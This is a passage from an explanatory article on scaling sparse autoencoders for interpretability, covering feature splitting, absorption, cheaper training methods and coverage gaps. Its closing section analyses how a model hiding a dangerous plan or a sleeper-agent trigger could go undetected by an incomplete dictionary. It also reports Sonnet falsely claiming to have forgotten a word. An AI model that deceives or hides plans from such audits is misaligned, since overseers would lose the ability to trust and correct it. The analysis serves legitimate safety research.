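The remaining error can still affect the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues split the error into two parts and added each separately to the reconstruction. They then replaced the layer's activity with the result and measured how much the model's predictions improved over using the reconstruction alone. Each part helped roughly in proportion to its size. Finding every sparse feature is therefore a separate goal from accounting for everything the layer does, which may need something other than sparse latents.

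### Splitting and new content

Comparing dictionaries gives more direct evidence about what the smaller ones lack. Sonnet's San Francisco latent split into two and then eleven latents in the larger dictionaries, which added detail to a topic the smallest dictionary already covered. The earthquake latents, however, appear to cover a new topic.

Splitting is hard to distinguish from new content by inspection. The largest dictionary has a latent for the Presidio, a park in San Francisco, near its Golden Gate Bridge latent. The Presidio latent could count as a fragment of an older San Francisco latent or as a previously missing concept, depending on how much of the park's meaning the older latent conveyed.

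In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues replaced this judgment with an experiment called stitching. They added a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent contained information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and they called it novel. If the error rose, the smaller dictionary already represented the latent's information and was now counting it twice. In that case, they could swap the latent for its counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

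Testing every combination would take too much computation, so they used the similarity between latents' directions as a shortcut. For the small model GPT-2, they classified a latent as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Adding these novel latents tended to reduce the error, while adding more similar ones tended to increase it.

In a dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half that size. The other 879 represent much the same content as the smaller dictionary's 768 latents. If they represent all of it, about 86% of the additional latents represent new content and the rest add finer detail.

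One of the novel latents responds to the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbors in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. On text that activates this latent, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger dictionary's is 0.29 higher. The smaller dictionary has therefore lost information about the phrase, not just split it across several latents.

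The researchers moved step by step from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288 by adding the novel latents and then swapping the others. Both kinds of change reduced the error on average. Their largest GPT-2 dictionary had 98,304 latents, and the last doubling still lowered the error from 1.21 to 1.14, with about the same number of active latents. Apparently, an even larger dictionary could add more, even for a model as small as GPT-2.

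Some of the novel latents may be due to chance as well as size, because dictionaries of the same size also differ between training runs. The shares in these tiny dictionaries may not apply to Sonnet. A dictionary of 768 latents still lacks many common concepts, while more of the latents added to a dictionary of millions may just split existing ones.

### Do latents from a small dictionary recur in a larger one?

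The new latents in a larger dictionary would be less of a gain if it lost latents that a smaller one had found. Robert Aizi checked for this in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, using a list of safety-related latents in the appendix of Anthropic's paper. The list includes 22 latents from the smallest Sonnet dictionary. Aizi searched it for similar latents from the largest dictionary and found a counterpart for 7 of the 22, such as two latents about biological weapons. Aizi found none for the other 15, which include latents for phishing attacks, political revolution and spying on someone.

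Aizi concluded from this that sparse autoencoders do not find a consistent set of features. If one feature in Claude were the key to making AI safe, a dictionary might include or miss it depending on the random starting point of the dictionary's training.

The list cannot support that conclusion. It contains 68 of the about 12 million living latents in the largest dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found latents of interest mainly by writing prompts about a topic and looking at what activated, and they did not present the list as exhaustive. The list omits safety-related latents from the same dictionary that the paper discusses elsewhere, including one for influence and manipulation and one for awareness of gender bias in professions.

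The problem is clearest in the list's section on situational awareness. All five of its latents come from the smallest dictionary, so Aizi's method counted them as lost unless another section contained a match. The largest dictionary may contain latents on this theme that the team did not list.

Matching by description is also subjective. Aizi recorded no counterpart for the phishing latent, although the list includes a scam and spam email latent from the largest dictionary. Yet Aizi matched "Seeming benign but being dangerous underneath" with descriptions of people fooling or tricking others, which is a rather loose fit.

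One commenter on Aizi's post made the same objection about exhaustiveness and estimated an 80% chance that at least some of the 15 had counterparts in the largest dictionary. Someone replied, conceding that this was plausible but arguing that some pairs matched so closely that Anthropic was unlikely to have chosen latents at random. That may be true, but a deliberate search for interesting examples can still miss most of them.

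A proper test would compare the directions of all the latents in both dictionaries, or run both on the same text and look for latents that activate on the same tokens. Outsiders could not do this for Sonnet without Anthropic's help. Aizi's question matters because a search for "all" features is hard to trust if each new dictionary drops some of the old ones, but the count of 7 out of 22 is not evidence of how often that happens.

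### Feature absorption

A broad latent can also remain in a larger dictionary but become less reliable. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studies this effect, in which a specific latent activates in place of the general one on some inputs.

The sparsity penalty favors absorbing one feature into another feature's latent. Suppose that a model represents "begins with L" and "lion" as perpendicular directions **a** and **b**, each of length 1, and that both are present at strength 1 on the word "lion". A dictionary with one latent for each direction activates both latents and incurs a penalty of 2λ. If the lion latent instead has the combined direction **a** + **b**, which has length √2, and the first-letter latent stays inactive, the reconstruction is still perfect but the penalty falls to about 1.41λ.

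Training therefore favors the second arrangement, in which the first-letter latent responds to words that begin with L, except "lion". Someone who looked only at the words that activate the latent would miss this exception, because "lion" is not among them.

Chanin and colleagues used first letters because they are easy to label, and tested dictionaries from Gemma Scope with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They trained simple classifiers that could use only *k* latents to recognize each letter. When they raised *k* from one to two, the score barely changed for N but jumped for L, a sign that the dictionary had split L between two latents.

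After allowing for such splits, they measured how often the letter's own latents failed on a word because a more specific latent represented the letter instead. This happened more often in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. In a test by Peng and colleagues, the best latent for an initial "a" missed most words beginning with "ab". This looks like the same effect, and it disappeared when they allowed more latents to be active.

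A larger dictionary is more likely to have a latent for a rare concept, but because of absorption, its latents for broad concepts may miss more examples. Reconstruction error doesn't reveal these misses because the reconstruction still contains the information. A dictionary could therefore have a latent for every concept on a list and still fail to detect many examples of those concepts.

### Is there one correct set of units?

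Anyone searching for all the features assumes that there is a definite set to find. Leask and colleagues call such a set canonical if it is unique, complete, and atomic. Unique means that different dictionaries would give the same set, and atomic means that its units do not break down into smaller ones. Their stitching results are evidence against completeness in the dictionaries they tested, and a second experiment gives reason to doubt that the latents are atomic.

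Their concern is that training for sparsity favors latents that represent combinations of features. For example, a network might represent three colors and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any colored shape, but each description needs two of them, such as "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary could have nine latents, one for each combination, and describe any object with only one. It would be sparser, but it would contain no new information and might have no latent for blue itself.

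Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder, which they called a meta-SAE, on the directions of another dictionary's latents instead of on the language model's activity. The original dictionary, for GPT-2, had 49,152 latents, and the meta-SAE described each with about four of its own 2,304 units.

A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words with a capital E. One for the Android operating system broke down into units for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Many of the meta-SAE's units closely resembled latents in an ordinary dictionary of 3,072 latents. This suggests the larger dictionary had partly combined concepts that a smaller one keeps separate.

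The researchers also gave a language model the explanations of a latent's component units and asked it to pick that latent from five candidates. It picked correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong candidates were chosen at random, and it is easier to tell Einstein from unrelated topics than from another German physicist.

The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. The remaining 45% may include whatever is specific to Einstein, in which case the Einstein latent is more than a sum of general ones. The breakdown also doesn't prove that the model uses the smaller pieces. A language model trained on a lot of text about Einstein could have a separate feature for him that also points partly toward science and Germany.

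In Sonnet's largest dictionary, one of the five latents that activate most strongly on the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge" represents that bridge. The other four respond to the word "bridge" in several languages, the word in the names of particular bridges, phrases containing "Golden Gate", and names of landmarks. The dictionary evidently still contains general concepts alongside specific combinations of them.

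Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features, and they recommend choosing a size to suit the task. They are unsure whether such canonical units exist. Their experiments covered only two small models, with dictionaries much smaller than Sonnet's, and models may still have canonical units even if sparse autoencoders fail to find them.

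A dictionary can be incomplete even if there is no canonical set of features. If it reconstructs "make sure" poorly, it is missing something, whichever units a researcher prefers. A realistic goal might therefore be a dictionary that is complete enough for a particular purpose, at a suitable level of detail.

### Features on curved surfaces

A growing dictionary can also use up latents on a feature that takes a continuous range of values. In the allocation model of Michaud and colleagues, this leaves rare features undiscovered when β is smaller than α, where β measures how quickly extra latents reduce the loss on a feature and α measures how quickly feature frequencies fall with rank.

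At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another cannot reduce the loss, so the marginal benefit has to be the same for every feature. The number of latents for the *i*th most common feature therefore follows

$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

When β is smaller than α, γ is greater than 1, so the sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ over all features is finite. Each of the most common features then takes a fixed share of the latents, no matter how large the dictionary is. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the most common feature would take about 34% of all latents and the top ten would take 71%.

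In the harmless case the loss falls with the number of latents as $N^{-\alpha}$, and in the harmful case as $N^{-\beta}$. Both look like steady progress, so a team that saw its loss follow a power law could not tell from the curve alone whether the new latents represented new features or only subdivided old ones.

The derivation assumes that each latent responds to only one feature and that different features occupy directions at right angles to each other. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that absorption violates the first assumption and that real features often violate the second. The model also requires surfaces on which adding latents keeps reducing the reconstruction error. In their artificial data, the error on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents, with β around 0.05.

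When the distance from the center varied, the benefit probably stopped at about two latents per dimension because that many can already represent any point in the space, whatever the shape of the surface. Latents can only be positive, so covering each axis takes two of them, pointing in opposite directions.

Evidence from real dictionaries is mixed. Michaud and colleagues checked Gemma Scope dictionaries for crowding, and in some of them, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbor. In the dictionary where these neighbors were dead, many of the surviving latents responded to single digits or letters. The researchers wonder whether training had begun to cover a surface with latents, then eliminated one of each pair that moved too close together.

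Crowding was more common in a dictionary of 7,680 latents for the image-recognition network Inception-v1, where a meaningful fraction of latents had a nearly identical neighbor. These could be duplicates instead of points on a surface, because an L1 penalty does little to prevent copies. The penalty is the same for two identical latents at half strength as for one at full strength.

The value of α is also uncertain. Besides measuring how often latents activate, Michaud and colleagues considered a more speculative estimate based on how language models improve with size, which gives an α of 0.07 or 0.34, depending on the study. With β still at 0.05, finding 85 times as many features would take about 90 or 290 times as many latents, compared with 570 times for an α of 0.5. With an α of 0.07, curved features would hardly affect the number of latents needed.

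For now, the number of living latents is best treated as an upper limit on the number of distinct features that a dictionary has captured with a single latent each. The evidence from Gemma Scope suggests that curved surfaces do not take up most living latents, but it covers only a few dictionaries for one small model. Michaud and colleagues also did not test surfaces that have few dimensions of their own but bend through many others, so what happens with those remains an open question.

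## Experiments on cheaper training and on rare concepts

Anthropic's researchers concluded that a complete search would take too much compute, and they suggested two ways to reduce the amount needed. Sparse autoencoders could be made more efficient to run, perhaps with a mixture of experts, which uses only part of a network on each input. Researchers could also help the autoencoders learn rare features from less data.

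Under the square rule, larger dictionaries and additional data contribute equally to the 7,000-fold increase in compute needed for a billion living latents. A method that reduces only the work per token still needs all the additional data.

### Switch sparse autoencoders

Even code that skips inactive latents has to run the encoder on every latent to find the active ones. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) avoided most of this work by dividing the dictionary among *N* small autoencoders, called experts, and using only one per token.

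1. A small extra layer, the router, computes a score for each expert and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
2. The expert with the highest probability receives the activation vector.
3. This expert keeps its *k* most active latents and builds a reconstruction from them.
4. The autoencoder multiplies the reconstruction by the expert's probability, so that training can adjust the router as well as the expert.

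If expert *j* has the highest probability, the output is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = p_j(\mathbf{x})\,E_j(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}) + \mathbf{b}$$

where $E_j$ is the expert's reconstruction and **b** is a learned constant vector. The router could end up sending nearly every token to the same few experts, so the researchers added a term to the loss:

$$N\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,P_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of tokens that expert *i* receives and $P_i$ is its average probability. The sum is 1 if all experts are used equally and *N* if one expert receives every token with probability 1.

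The router is tiny, so a Switch autoencoder with *N* experts needs about 1/*N* of the usual arithmetic per token. Mudide and colleagues tested it mainly on GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters, using 820 million tokens. The Switch autoencoder often reached the same reconstruction error as an ordinary TopK autoencoder with about a tenth of the compute.

In one set of experiments, the researchers kept the compute per token fixed and used up to eight experts with 24,576 latents each. The resulting dictionaries, with up to 196,608 latents, had less error than ordinary ones at the same sparsity. In another set, they divided a total of 24,576 latents among up to 128 experts. This reduced the arithmetic per token by a factor of up to 128, but reconstruction was consistently worse than with TopK. At equal quality, the reduction is therefore closer to a factor of 10 than 128.

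Duplicated latents probably account for much of the lost quality. Each token uses one expert, so a feature that appears in several kinds of text may need a latent in several experts. In the Switch dictionaries, 5–10% of latents had a neighbor with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with almost none in the TopK dictionaries. Mudide and colleagues suspect that the duplicates are mostly frequent features. A rare feature confined to one kind of text might need only one copy, but they did not test whether their dictionaries contained particular rare concepts.

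On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a Switch dictionary with eight experts explained 95.5% of the variance, almost as much as the 96.1% for a TopK dictionary of the same size. The design did worse on the outputs of attention and MLP layers. It also saves no memory for weights, because the router may send the next token to any expert. However, different GPUs can hold different experts, which could make the design practical for very large runs.

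### Keeping latents alive

Reducing the number of dead latents also reduces the compute needed to train a dictionary. A latent stays dead because training adjusts it only when it is active. If a latent's output is zero, a small change to its encoder weights leaves the output at zero, so the reconstruction error doesn't change and training can't use it to improve the latent.

TopK does not solve this problem by itself, because latents outside the top *k* still receive no correction. Fixing the number of active latents at *k* only removes the need for an L1 penalty and avoids shrinkage. For its GPT-4 dictionary, OpenAI added an auxiliary loss that corrects the silent latents closest to activating and pushes them toward whatever the dictionary is missing.

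In June 2024, Anthropic confirmed that TopK greatly improved the balance between accuracy and sparsity, even without the auxiliary loss. In a blind rating of 100 latents, there was no discernible difference in interpretability between the designs. But TopK produced more latents that were very frequently active. With 100 latents allowed per token, dozens were active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and most of these seemed impossible to interpret.

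Anthropic adopted a different remedy in the training recipe it published in January 2025. Each latent has its own learned activation threshold, and a small penalty applies whenever the latent falls short of it. The penalty pushes inactive latents to activate, and the team found it "extremely helpful in reducing dead features". The recipe also sets the initial offsets so that about 10,000 latents are active on each token at the start of training. Anthropic did not say what share of latents still died.

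In OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary, 93% of latents were alive, compared with 35% in Sonnet's largest dictionary, so it had about 2.7 times as many living latents for the same total number. Eliminating all dead latents would raise this factor only to 2.9. Some revived latents may also duplicate others, so the gain in distinct features could be smaller.

### Low-precision training

Memory also limits the size of a dictionary. During training, a GPU has to store every weight, its gradient, and two running averages that the optimizer uses to update the weight. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire at the interpretability company Goodfire, tested how many bits these numbers need.

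The main comparison used dictionaries of 32,768 latents for one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B. Storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32 made no measurable difference. With the running averages in 8 bits, the average score on 113 classification tasks fell by 0.0027 for Gemma, less than the 0.0056 spread between full-precision runs with different random seeds.

On the first token of a sequence, where the model's activity is unusually strong, the 8-bit version's error was 23 times that of the full-precision version, although neither had trained on these tokens. The two versions had similar errors on another kind of token excluded from training, where the activity is weaker than usual, so the strength of the activity seems to be the problem. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the errors average out, reduced the error on first tokens to about twice that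 of full precision. The test is not evidence about rare concepts, because such inputs, which chanind-goodfire called rare, are unusual in magnitude rather than topic.

A second technique saves memory by recalculating large intermediate results in blocks instead of storing them. Together, the two techniques let a dictionary of 1,048,576 latents fit on a single Nvidia H100 GPU alongside Gemma 2 2B. Recalculation alone allowed 524,288 latents at full precision, so adding low precision doubled the number. At 262,144 latents, it also made each training step about 1.4 times faster.

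The million-latent run lasted only 200 steps, enough to show that training works but not that it produces a good dictionary. At the measured speed, training on the 16 billion tokens that Google DeepMind used for its million-latent dictionaries would take about 35 days on this GPU.

chanind-goodfire tested the quality of dictionaries with up to 524,288 latents. The largest scored no better on the classification tasks than dictionaries a sixteenth of the size. All of them scored between 0.77 and 0.80, while a classifier with access to the layer's full activity scored 0.93. The benchmark is too insensitive to dictionary size to show whether the larger dictionaries found more rare concepts.

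For the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model, a dictionary of a billion latents for one layer would have about 16 trillion parameters. With 16-bit weights and 8-bit running averages, these would take up about 66 terabytes, or the memory of more than 800 H100s. Large AI companies have that many H100s, so the amount of computation is a bigger obstacle than the memory.

### How far these savings go together

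The gains so far address different parts of the cost and might multiply, although none of these experiments combined them.

| Change | Where the gain was measured | Latents | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch design | GPT-2 small | up to 196,608 | about 10 times less compute for the same error |
| Fewer dead latents | GPT-4, compared with Sonnet | 16 million | about 2.7 times as many living latents |
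| Low precision | Gemma 2 2B | 262,144 | about 1.4 times faster |

Together, the savings multiply to a factor of about 38, compared with the 7,000-fold increase needed to reach a billion living latents. In the hypothetical example, they would lower the compute needed for one layer from about 150 times the model's training compute to about 4 times, and for all 80 layers from 12,000 times to about 320 times.

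The tenfold saving from the Switch design is the least certain part of this estimate, because it comes from dictionaries thousands of times smaller than the target. It could also be too low, since Mudide and colleagues expect larger savings on larger language models, and a billion latents could be divided among many more experts.

### Attribution SAEs

The other approach is to learn rare features from less data, and Anthropic's main hope for this was the Attribution SAE. Ordinary SAE training uses only the model's activations. In April 2024, Anthropic proposed also using gradients, which measure how much a small change in each activation would affect the model's prediction error. It reasoned that a feature both represents something in the input and influences the output. It expected only a few features to be present at a time, and only a few to influence any given prediction.

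If **g** is the gradient of the language model's prediction error at the chosen layer, the proposed loss for one token is

$$\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i+\alpha\sum_i\left|f_i\,(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{g})\right|+\beta\left|(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})\cdot\mathbf{g}\right|$$

The first two terms are the usual reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. In the third, $f_i(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{g})$ estimates how much latent *i* affects the prediction error, so the penalty favors explanations in which few latents affect that error. The last term penalizes reconstruction errors that would change the model's predictions. λ, α and β set the weight of each penalty.

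The gradients would double the amount of stored data, since each gradient has as many numbers as the activity. Computing them for the hypothetical model would take about 0.2 trillion operations per token, compared with 0.07 trillion for the activity alone. Both are much smaller than the 3.3 trillion for training the dictionary of 34 million latents, so even a modest reduction in the data needed would offset the compute needed for the gradients.

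Anthropic briefly tried the method on a one-layer transformer, where its latents and ordinary ones seemed "about equally good". The team did not consider this conclusive and planned to return to the idea, though perhaps not for a few months. It does not seem to have published a further test, and its January 2025 recipe has no gradient term.

The closest follow-up came from Brigham Young University. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, found that adding gradients to the loss tended to be unstable and expensive, so they used them to choose which latents are active. Their Gradient SAE keeps the *k* latents with the highest values of

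$$z_i + \beta\,z_i\left|\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{g}\right|$$

where $z_i$ is the latent's activation before the selection and β is a constant, unrelated to the one above. A latent with a modest activation can therefore be selected if it has a large effect on the model's prediction.

The main experiments used one layer of GPT-2 small and about 14 million tokens. With 32 active latents, 34% of the latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK, though a latent counted as dead after only five batches without activation. When the researchers used latents to steer the model, the tokens associated with each latent gained on average more than five times as much probability as with TopK. Human raters found the two kinds of latents about equally interpretable.

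These are useful improvements, but Olmo and colleagues did not measure whether gradients reduce the number of examples needed to learn a feature. Their median latent was active on 0.24% of tokens (about 1 in 400), and a sample of 14 million tokens would almost certainly contain no example of a one-in-a-billion concept. The idea behind Attribution SAEs therefore remains untested on the problem Anthropic hoped it would solve.

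### Specialized SAEs

Researchers can give the autoencoder more examples of the concepts they care about, instead of trying to make it learn more from each example. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) developed this idea into the Specialized SAE in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They train it in three steps.

1. They choose a small set of seed texts from a domain, such as physics.
2. They search a large general collection for similar text.
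3. They continue training an existing general-purpose dictionary on what they found.

For physics, they started with 9,200 tokens from arXiv papers and retrieved 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The language model was Gemma 2B, which predates Gemma 2 2B, and the dictionary had 16,384 latents. The experiments took less than 12 hours on four Nvidia A6000 GPUs.

Searching for texts by comparing numerical representations of their meaning worked better than searching by keyword. Ranking the results by their estimated influence on training helped slightly more. Training repeatedly on the seed texts improved results on similar papers but worsened them on physics questions in another format, probably because the dictionary had learned the style of the papers.

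To check for rare concepts, Muhamed and colleagues looked at the ten tokens that each latent most strongly promotes in the model's output. Rare physics tokens appeared on these lists considerably more often for the specialized dictionary than for one trained further on general text. This evidence is indirect, because a latent can promote a rare word without being dedicated to its meaning.

Their practical test used Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, to classify people in short biographies as professors or nurses. All the professors in the classifier's training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier relied largely on gender. The researchers removed the latents most responsible for this reliance. Accuracy for the worst-classified combination of gender and profession rose from 24.4% to 76.0% with a general dictionary and to 88.5% with a specialized one. They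 trained the specialized dictionary on 8 million tokens retrieved using only five biographies.

When they retrained the classifier after removing the latents, the advantage nearly disappeared, with 89.0% for the general dictionary and 89.5% for the specialized one. They also needed labeled biographies from all four groups to choose which latents to remove. Gender and common professions are not rare concepts, so the experiment mostly tests how well a dictionary fits a domain.

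#### Giving rare examples more weight

Even text from one domain has common and rare concepts, and ordinary training favors the common ones because it minimizes the average loss. Muhamed and colleagues also tried a tilted loss, which gives more weight to tokens the dictionary reconstructs badly:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}=\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{t\,\mathcal{L}_i}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on token *i* of *n*, and *t* controls the tilt. Suppose 99 tokens have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5. The ordinary average is 1.04. With *t* = 2 the tilted loss is about 2.7, and for very large *t* it approaches 5, the loss on the worst token.

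On a model with a million parameters and a dictionary of 64 latents, the tilted loss reduced the error on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error. In the physics experiment, it increased the share of rare tokens among those represented and made the latents' explanations more accurate in an automated test. The latents also became broader, which makes a concept easier to detect but harder to control precisely. A badly reconstructed token may be noise rather than a rare concept, and the tilted loss treats both the same way.

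#### How much selection could save

Muhamed and colleagues did not report how much compute their method saves per concept, but Anthropic's threshold rule allows a rough estimate. Suppose a concept appears once in a billion tokens and all its mentions are in 1% of the text. In that 1%, it appears once in 10 million tokens. If the rule holds for the selected text, about 10 million living latents would be enough instead of a billion, and training would need a hundredth of the data. The compute would fall by a factor of 10,000, more than the 7,000 needed.

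This saving applies to one domain only. Covering all the text would take 100 such dictionaries, so the total compute would fall by a factor of 100. Each token would pass through a hundredth of the latents, as in a Switch autoencoder with 100 perfectly specialized experts. Real domains overlap, and every dictionary would need its own latents for grammar and other general features, so the actual saving would be smaller.

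#### Adding data on biological weapons

Anthropic tested data selection on Sonnet itself. In September 2024, it reported adding synthetic text about biological weapons to the autoencoder's training data because its largest dictionary had few latents specific to the topic. Before the change, the most relevant latents concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things, such as bombs and recreational drugs. Afterward, the most important latent for identifying harmful biology prompts responded to text about modifying pathogens, and another important one responded to text about dispersing viral particles.

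Sonnet did not change between the two runs, so its own training cannot explain why the first dictionary lacked these latents. This supports the view that some gaps come from the autoencoder's data rather than from anything missing in the model. Anthropic called the result a potential solution to the coverage problem, but gave no dictionary size, amount of added text or count of new latents, so readers cannot calculate a factor.

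#### What choosing a domain gives up

Selecting data requires knowing what to look for, which gives up one of the main advantages of sparse autoencoders. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word, and it falsely replied that it had. They noticed that a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When they strengthened it, Sonnet responded with the word and said that it could not forget. The researchers might not have thought to collect text about internal conflict beforehand.

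Data selection also works best for concepts with a recognizable subject matter. A search can find physics texts by their vocabulary, but a hidden motive may appear in a business email, a novel or a piece of code. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that poor or unrepresentative seed texts can leave gaps in the dictionary. A specialized dictionary is therefore a good way to investigate a known risk, but finding no suspicious latent in it is weak evidence that the model has no other dangerous concepts.

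### Cross-layer transcoders

In 2025, Anthropic's published work concentrated less on cataloguing one layer and more on tracing how features interact. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $\mathbf{a}^{m}$ is the list of latent activations at layer *m*, the reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ is

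$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}=\sum_{m=1}^{\ell}W^{m\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{m}$$

where $W^{m\to\ell}$ contains the directions that latents at layer *m* add at layer ℓ.

Counting all layers, the team trained versions with up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The research model's largest version averages about 590,000 latents for each of the 17 layers it covers, far fewer than the roughly 12 million living latents in Sonnet's middle layer.

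The design increases the compute needed for each latent. In the 17-layer version, a latent has ten vectors on average (one encoder and nine decoder vectors), compared with two in an ordinary single-layer dictionary. Part of this increase may be offset if fewer latents repeat the same feature at different layers. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge "significant up-front cost and effort" but consider it worthwhile because the resulting circuits are simpler and easier to interpret.

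When the researchers replaced all the MLPs in the research model with the largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy predictions did not inflate the result. Errors accumulate from layer to layer. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add the missing activity back as error terms, which makes the output match exactly. The method does not explain where those terms come from or why attention moves information between tokens.

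The transcoder's loss combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty and, like the January 2025 recipe, doesn't use gradients from the language model's predictions. Cross-layer transcoders reduce the problem of features spread over layers, but they don't provide any of the thousandfold saving needed for full coverage. Even the 30 million latents for Haiku are only 3% of a billion, and they have to cover the whole model.

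### Methods in 2026

Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders, and in June 2026 it described them as a valuable tool for studying safety-related behavior. Researchers typically find a conversation in which a model behaves worryingly, identify the important active latents, and use them to monitor other conversations or trace the behavior's causes. This can work with an incomplete dictionary if it contains the relevant latents.

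Anthropic emphasized the practical difficulty of reading so many latents, since even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of activations. Its Fellows Program therefore experimented with turn-averaged autoencoders, which reconstruct the average activity over a whole conversation turn instead of the activity at each token. A 500-token turn then has one set of active latents to inspect instead of 500.

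The Fellows tested this on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, the model wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 is 95. The strongest latents in an ordinary dictionary were about numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged latent was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But they were less specific. The judge could use them to pick the right turn out of ten in 74% of cases, compared with 95% for ordinary latents.

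Anthropic is also exploring alternatives to lists of latents. In May 2026, Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, announced that it was working with Anthropic on natural language autoencoders, which use text rather than a fixed set of latents.

Turn-averaging reduces the work of reading a dictionary, but it probably makes brief appearances of rare concepts harder to detect. A concept active on only one token of a 500-token turn contributes 1/500 of its usual strength to the average.

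## What partial coverage means for safety work

Even with the reductions in compute measured so far, full coverage of a frontier model is far out of reach, so anyone who uses sparse autoencoders for safety has to work with an incomplete dictionary. How much the gaps matter depends on what the user is trying to show. Templeton and colleagues hoped that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether a model that appears safe during training will stay safe in use. That would require evidence that nothing dangerous is present, which is hard to get from an incomplete dictionary.

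### What silence proves

Suppose auditors suspect a model of hiding a dangerous plan. They run it on test prompts, read the active latents and find nothing suspicious. If the dictionary has no latent for the plan, they might find nothing even if the plan exists.

Let *p* be the probability, before the audit, that the model has the plan, and *q* the probability that the audit would reveal it. Ignoring false alarms, the probability that the model has the plan after a clean audit is

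$$\frac{p\,(1-q)}{1-p\,q}$$

The audit has to succeed at four steps, so *q* is a product:

$$q = c\,e\,s\,r$$

Here *c* is the probability that the dictionary has a latent for the plan, *e* that the test prompts lead the model to represent the plan, *s* that the latent then activates, and *r* that an auditor recognizes what the latent means. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

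If *p* is 10%, *c* is 60% (the same as the coverage of the London boroughs), and the other three values are each 80%, a clean audit lowers the probability of a hidden plan from 10% to about 7%. With a complete dictionary, it would fall to about 5%. If the dictionary had latents for only 1% of such plans, the probability would stay at almost exactly 10%.

Incomplete coverage and the difficulty of recognizing the right latents therefore both limit safety work. Templeton and colleagues, for example, asked Sonnet to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Latents for the Los Angeles Lakers and California were among the five with the largest effect on the answer, but they ranked only 70th and 97th by strength of activation. The team found them by measuring effects on that answer. Auditors can't narrow their search this way unless they know which answer to suspect.

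A rare trigger can be missed both when the dictionary is trained and when the model is tested. A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave normally until it meets a particular trigger, such as a phrase. If the phrase never occurs in the dictionary's training text, there is little reason to expect a latent for it, and its feature may be among those that Olah considered effectively impossible to resolve. If the test prompts don't contain the phrase either, even a complete dictionary would not reveal the trigger.

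A plan with no latent of its own could still activate more general latents, so the calculation may be too pessimistic about such plans. Sonnet's dictionaries contain general latents for secrecy and for biding one's time, for example. Templeton and colleagues also noticed that many latents respond to both abstract discussion and concrete examples. One responds to discussions of security vulnerabilities and to code that contains them. The researchers suggested that a dictionary trained on abstract discussion of a danger might therefore detect specific instances of it.

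"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes this observation as very preliminary. Activations of general latents are also ambiguous warnings, because a secrecy latent may activate on a surprise party as well as on a harmful plot.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Aizi expressed the worry about coverage as a conditional probability. Anthropic had measured specificity, the probability that a concept is present given that its latent activates. Aizi asked for the probability that the autoencoder finds a feature, given that the feature is important. To estimate this, researchers would have to name features in advance and then look for them, which Aizi called finding "called-shot" features. The borough test is an example. Aizi's count of latents that recur in a larger dictionary is poor evidence about this probability, but the question is valid without it.

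Aizi also considered using a latent as an alarm. From Anthropic's published histogram, Aizi estimated that at least 90% of the Golden Gate Bridge latent's activations are weak, and a typical one occurs on text unrelated to the bridge. A system that shut down a model whenever its code error latent activated would have too many false alarms, while a higher threshold would miss some real errors.

### Hand-picked examples

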